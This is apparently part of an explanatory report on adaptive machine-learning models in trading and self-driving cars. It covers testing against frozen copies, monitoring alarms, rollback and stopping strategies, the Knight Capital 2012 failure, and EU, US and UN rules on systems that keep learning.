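| Fault | Added to the squared error | Frozen copy wins above |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.0499 per unit of variance | A variance of 2.2 |
| Constant bias | The square of the bias | A bias of 0.245 |
| Late readings | 0.01 per step of delay | About 6 steps |
| Readings missing at random | 0.055 × (1 / share received − 1) | 52 percent missing |

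Bias deserves the most attention, because a bias of 0.245 is only a quarter of the typical noise and would be hard to spot in the readings. The faults also add up. A noise variance of 1.5, a delay of two steps and a bias of 0.13 are each well within their limits, but together they raise the error to 0.157, which is higher than the frozen copy's error.

This comparison favours the frozen copy, since only that copy receives exact resets. If the adaptive model gets the same resets, the break-even noise variance rises to about 2.75. Without resets, choosing the best adaptation rate for each noise level raises it only to about 2.6. With exact resets every 18 steps, the frozen copy would do as well as the adaptive model even at normal noise.

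The test also has to be long, because the frozen copy's average squared error varies widely from one 30-step cycle to the next. Measuring it to within 10 percent takes about 130 cycles, or 4,000 readings.

### Why a replay can mislead

The first three steps replay recorded data, which cannot respond to the model, so they would not reveal a bias caused by the model's effect on its own input. For example, if the true spread is about 10 cents and a trading program's quotes have a loop gain of only one fortieth, the setting converges to about 10.26 cents. At normal noise, that bias alone makes the adaptive model worse than the frozen copy.

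The error can be much larger when influence is stronger. In the simplified Flash Crash model, a replay would predict that the program takes 42 minutes to finish selling, but feedback from its own sales could cut that to 14.

In driving, open-loop and closed-loop scores can rank systems in opposite orders. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*. The open-loop score measured how closely a planned path matched a human driver's actual path. The planner that scored best used the centre line of the lane and the car's own recent motion, and ignored all other road users. It did badly in closed-loop simulation, where a planner built on simple rules did far better.

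A replay also puts the car back on the recorded path at every frame, so small mistakes cannot accumulate. This is one reason why frozen driving models collided on most of Fang and his co-authors' noisy closed-loop runs, while under 1 percent of UniAD's planned paths led to a collision in the replay. The figures are not directly comparable, since a run contains many planned paths, but a developer who saw only the replay would badly underestimate the danger. In both settings, adapting prevented about a third of the extra collisions that noise caused, though the closed-loop test was so small that this agreement could be due to chance.

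Closed-loop tests have a weakness too, because simulated drivers and traders react the way the programmer assumed they would. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of draft UN rules, says the rules require simulation tools to be credible and manufacturers to understand the tools' limits. For an adaptive model, the engineer should repeat the test over a range of loop gains, then measure the actual gain in a small live trial by deliberately changing the setting.

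### What to watch in service

Laboratory tests cannot cover every fault, so the operator also needs alarms. An alarm on the size of updates is the easiest to build. In the running example, the typical update size is 0.10. If the typical noise triples, it grows to 0.29, and the change shows within about ten readings. But this alarm misses slow drift, in which every update looks normal but slightly too many point the same way. It also misses a noisy sensor if a cap already limits each update.

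The direction of updates reveals drift sooner. In a healthy model, 100 updates of 0.10 in random directions typically produce a net change of about 1. If each update is also shifted upward by 0.02, the shifts add another 2, which is just enough to stand out. Either a drifting sensor or a real trend can trigger the alarm, so someone has to check the cause.

Measuring how far a model has moved from its approved settings can detect gradual change from any cause, including a lean too small to trigger the direction alarm. However, a good model also moves away from those settings as the world changes. In the example, the true value typically moves by 1 over 100 readings and by 10 over 10,000, so a limit that suits the first day will give false alarms later. For neural networks, distance can also be a poor measure of damage, as Luo and his co-authors found with language models that trained on their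 own text.

Error on independent data is the most direct measure, because the model's predictions can appear perfectly accurate while its own influence keeps the setting at the wrong value. A car might compare its estimates with a sensor that isn't used in the update, and a trading firm might score the model on shares it doesn't trade. Detection is slow, since a rise in the error rate from 5 to 8 percent takes about 210 checks to reach two standard errors. The measure also fails if both sensors share a fault, or if the developer has reused the same test data so often that updates pass by luck.

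Finally, the operator should watch for oscillation in both the settings and the output. A simple method is to count how often successive changes reverse direction and check whether the swings grow. This takes several cycles, by which time a fast instability may already have done damage. Log entries must also be frequent enough to show the true rate of oscillation. The unstable device that illustrated parameter drift swung about 1.4 times a second, but a log with one entry per second would show about 0.4 swings a second, which an engineer could mistake for a harmless change in the adaptation loop.

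More alarms catch more faults but also produce more false alarms. If each car has five alarms, and each alarm goes off wrongly once in 1,000 hours, a fleet of 1,000 cars would have about five false alarms an hour. If each false alarm stops a car in traffic, the monitoring itself becomes a hazard.

### Freeze, restore or stop

The mildest response is to freeze the settings and let the control loop continue. In the running example, suppose the typical noise triples without warning. Adapting at the old rate raises the error variance from 0.095 toward 0.49, while freezing the setting at the start of the burst raises it by only 0.01 per reading. Freezing gives the smaller error for the first 40 readings. If the noise lasts longer, the operator needs either a lower adaptation rate or an independent measurement.

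A late alarm removes most of that benefit. After ten noisy readings, the error variance has already reached 0.44, and freezing would keep it there. Restoring a copy saved just before the burst lowers it to about 0.195. An adaptive system should therefore save its settings regularly and keep several old versions, because the latest one may date from after the fault began.

Old versions become less useful with time. In this example, settings that were exactly right 100 readings ago now have an error variance of 1, so restoring them would be worse than keeping the damaged ones. An operator who restores old settings also has to restore everything that goes with them, such as the filter's estimate of its own error. In a controller, the switch should be gradual or pass a stability check.

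Freezing the settings or restoring earlier ones works only if the control loop is safe with fixed settings. If the control loop itself is faulty, or a sensor it needs has failed, the system has to hand over to a simpler controller or stop. The designer should decide in advance which alarm triggers which response, because staff may choose badly during an emergency.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

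On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because its software kept trading after it had filled its customers' orders. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the fault was a missing feedback signal. The failure did not involve any adaptive settings.

Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old function in the router, called Power Peg, had once counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003, moved the counting to another part of the code in 2005, and did not retest the function. In July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg, so orders with that flag started Power Peg on the eighth server.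 Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router never received that information.

The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, an average of roughly 19,000 per order. A check comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it could have caught this almost immediately. The trades also moved prices. Knight accounted for more than half the volume in 37 stocks whose prices moved by over 10 percent.

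Knight had warnings but no automatic stop. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed those messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the router. The monitoring screen did not show the limits, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

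By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold short $3.15 billion of others, meaning it sold shares it did not own. If these positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in under a second, and even an automatic stop set at $200 million would have acted within about 80 seconds.

Staff made the losses worse when they tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. An earlier version is a safe fallback only if it still works with the rest of the system, so engineers have to test a rollback as carefully as a release.

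### When stopping is dangerous

Knight was still at risk after it stopped the router, because it held $6.65 billion of unwanted positions. Each 1 percent move in prices against those positions would cost it another $66.5 million. A trading system therefore needs separate controls for cancelling waiting orders, blocking new positions and closing existing ones. Closing everything at once can push prices further against the firm, and many firms withdrawing together can leave a market without buyers, as happened to individual shares in the Flash Crash.

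Traders may also react to the prospect of a halt. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading after a 5 percent fall in a main share index and closed the market after 7 percent. The rule closed the market on two of its first four days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading. The regulator then suspended the rule and said it had drawn prices toward the threshold, because investors rushed to sell before trading stopped.

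Stopping on a road can be dangerous because other vehicles may hit the stopped car. Suppose a car stops in a motorway lane just past a bend, where drivers can see only 100 metres ahead. A driver at 70 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs 117 metres to stop, and hits the car at about 34 mph. If the car instead slows to 45 mph and continues to the next exit, the same driver gets only 26 metres closer to it before matching its speed. Slowing down is safer than stopping here, provided that the car can still steer and detect what is ahead.

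The manoeuvre used to stop a vehicle can also cause harm. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally the better choice, but the software had misclassified the type of collision. Cruise recalled the software the next month so that its cars would remain stationary after such a crash.

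After a failure, a self-driving car should reach a stopped state that regulators call a minimal risk condition. *ADS* (2026), an April proposal from the engineering association SAE International, points out a gap in the draft UN rules on reporting these stops. Manufacturers would have to report a failure to reach that condition, but not a stop in an unsafe place or a conflict with other traffic on the way to it. An operator who counts only failed stops could therefore miss the most dangerous of the completed ones.

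A noisy signal should not trigger a stop by itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) applies this principle to automated valet parking. If a position error makes a car appear to leave its permitted area, the car may continue as soon as it confirms that it is still inside. Waiting for confirmation is reasonable there because the speed limit is 30 km/h. At motorway speed, the car would travel much further before confirming its position.

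### Europe's AI Act and systems that keep learning

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act deals most directly with adaptive models. It requires providers of "high-risk" systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. Providers must also address any such feedback loops. The Act lets them declare in advance how a system will change as it learns. Declared changes do not require a new assessment, which gives providers a reason to set firm limits on adaptation. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act with this year's amendments.

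As of December 2026, Article 15 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Even then, it will not directly cover most of the systems discussed here. The list of high-risk uses does not include trading. Only a few articles of the Act apply to cars and certain other products, and Article 15 is not one of them. Under the regulation, the laws for those products are to include corresponding requirements in due course. Until they do, developers have to rely on the rules for each industry.

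### Rules for trading systems

The main US rule is the SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010. Brokers must have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that are clearly wrong or duplicated. They must review these controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify them. Knight paid $12 million to settle charges under the rule, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under it. The rule applies equally to fixed and adaptive programs, which is a strength because a limit on orders works even if nobody understands why the program is sending them.

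The EU's rules cover testing in more detail. Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, requires firms to test trading algorithms before first use and before any substantial update, in an environment separate from live trading. Firms must also validate their systems every year, monitor trading in real time with alerts within five seconds, and be able to cancel all their unfilled orders immediately. An algorithm that has repeated a strategy a preset number of times must switch off until a member of staff restarts it, which would have been a suitable control for the fault at Knight.

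The phrase "substantial update" is hard to apply to adaptive models. A program that changes slightly every day may never make a single substantial update, even though its settings after a year are very different from those the firm tested. The firm can address this by counting a substantial update whenever the settings have moved a fixed total distance from the tested ones, however many steps that took.

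Market-wide halts are a last resort when firms' own controls fail. Under rules US exchanges adopted after the Flash Crash, trading in all shares pauses for 15 minutes if, before 3:25 p.m., the S&P 500 falls 7 percent from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 percent. A fall of 20 percent at any time closes the market for the day. Trading in a single share also pauses if its price moves too far too fast. The EU has no single halt for all its markets, but requires each trading venue to be able to pause trading after a large price move. These halts would not necessarily stop a faulty program from losing money. Knight's errors were spread over 154 shares, with purchases in some and sales in others.

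### Rules for self-driving cars and software updates

The UN's vehicle standards forum approved rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. The rules set common safety requirements and a shared method for checking that vehicles meet them, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that manufacturers will have to show that a system poses no unreasonable risk, submit their safety management to audits, monitor performance continuously and store safety data.

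The binding version, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. Under a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, member countries have six months to object, and the regulation takes effect after that unless more than a fifth of them object. The EU limits each type of fully automated vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year. In March, the Commission lifted that cap for cars whose automation only parks them.

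UN Regulation No. 156, on software updates, applies in the EU and other countries that have adopted it, but not in the US. In the EU, it has covered new types of vehicle since 2022. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, it expanded in July 2026 to cover all new complete vehicles whose manufacturers send updates that affect approved features.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires a manufacturer to record each update's purpose, the systems it may affect, whether it changes anything the authorities approved, and confirmation that it passed testing. If an update fails, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. Zastrow (2021), in slides from the carmaker Stellantis, says the regulation is meant to keep a vehicle's software in line with its approval throughout the vehicle's life.

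These requirements suit software released in separate versions. A model that changes its weights at every camera frame would produce thousands of versions an hour, and nobody could record and approve each one. The practical options are to approve a range within which the weights may move, or to ban such changes.

Experts advising the UN have leaned toward keeping models fixed. GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a record from a site that tracks vehicle regulation, reports that the carmakers' representative agreed that new AI software needs approval before use if it affects an approved feature. At a 2023 meeting, France's expert welcomed the principle of validating software and then freezing it. The expert from the International Telecommunication Union advised the group to consider a general ban on online learning in vehicles, according to the discussion recorded with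 CLEPA and OICA's *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023).

Those statements are advice and not law. A UN group on AI in vehicles is writing a reference document, which GlobalAutoRegs lists for submission in June 2027. Until regulators set a clear rule, a manufacturer that wants settings to change on the road can make the strongest case by declaring the permitted range in advance and testing the car at the edges of that range as well as at the approved values.
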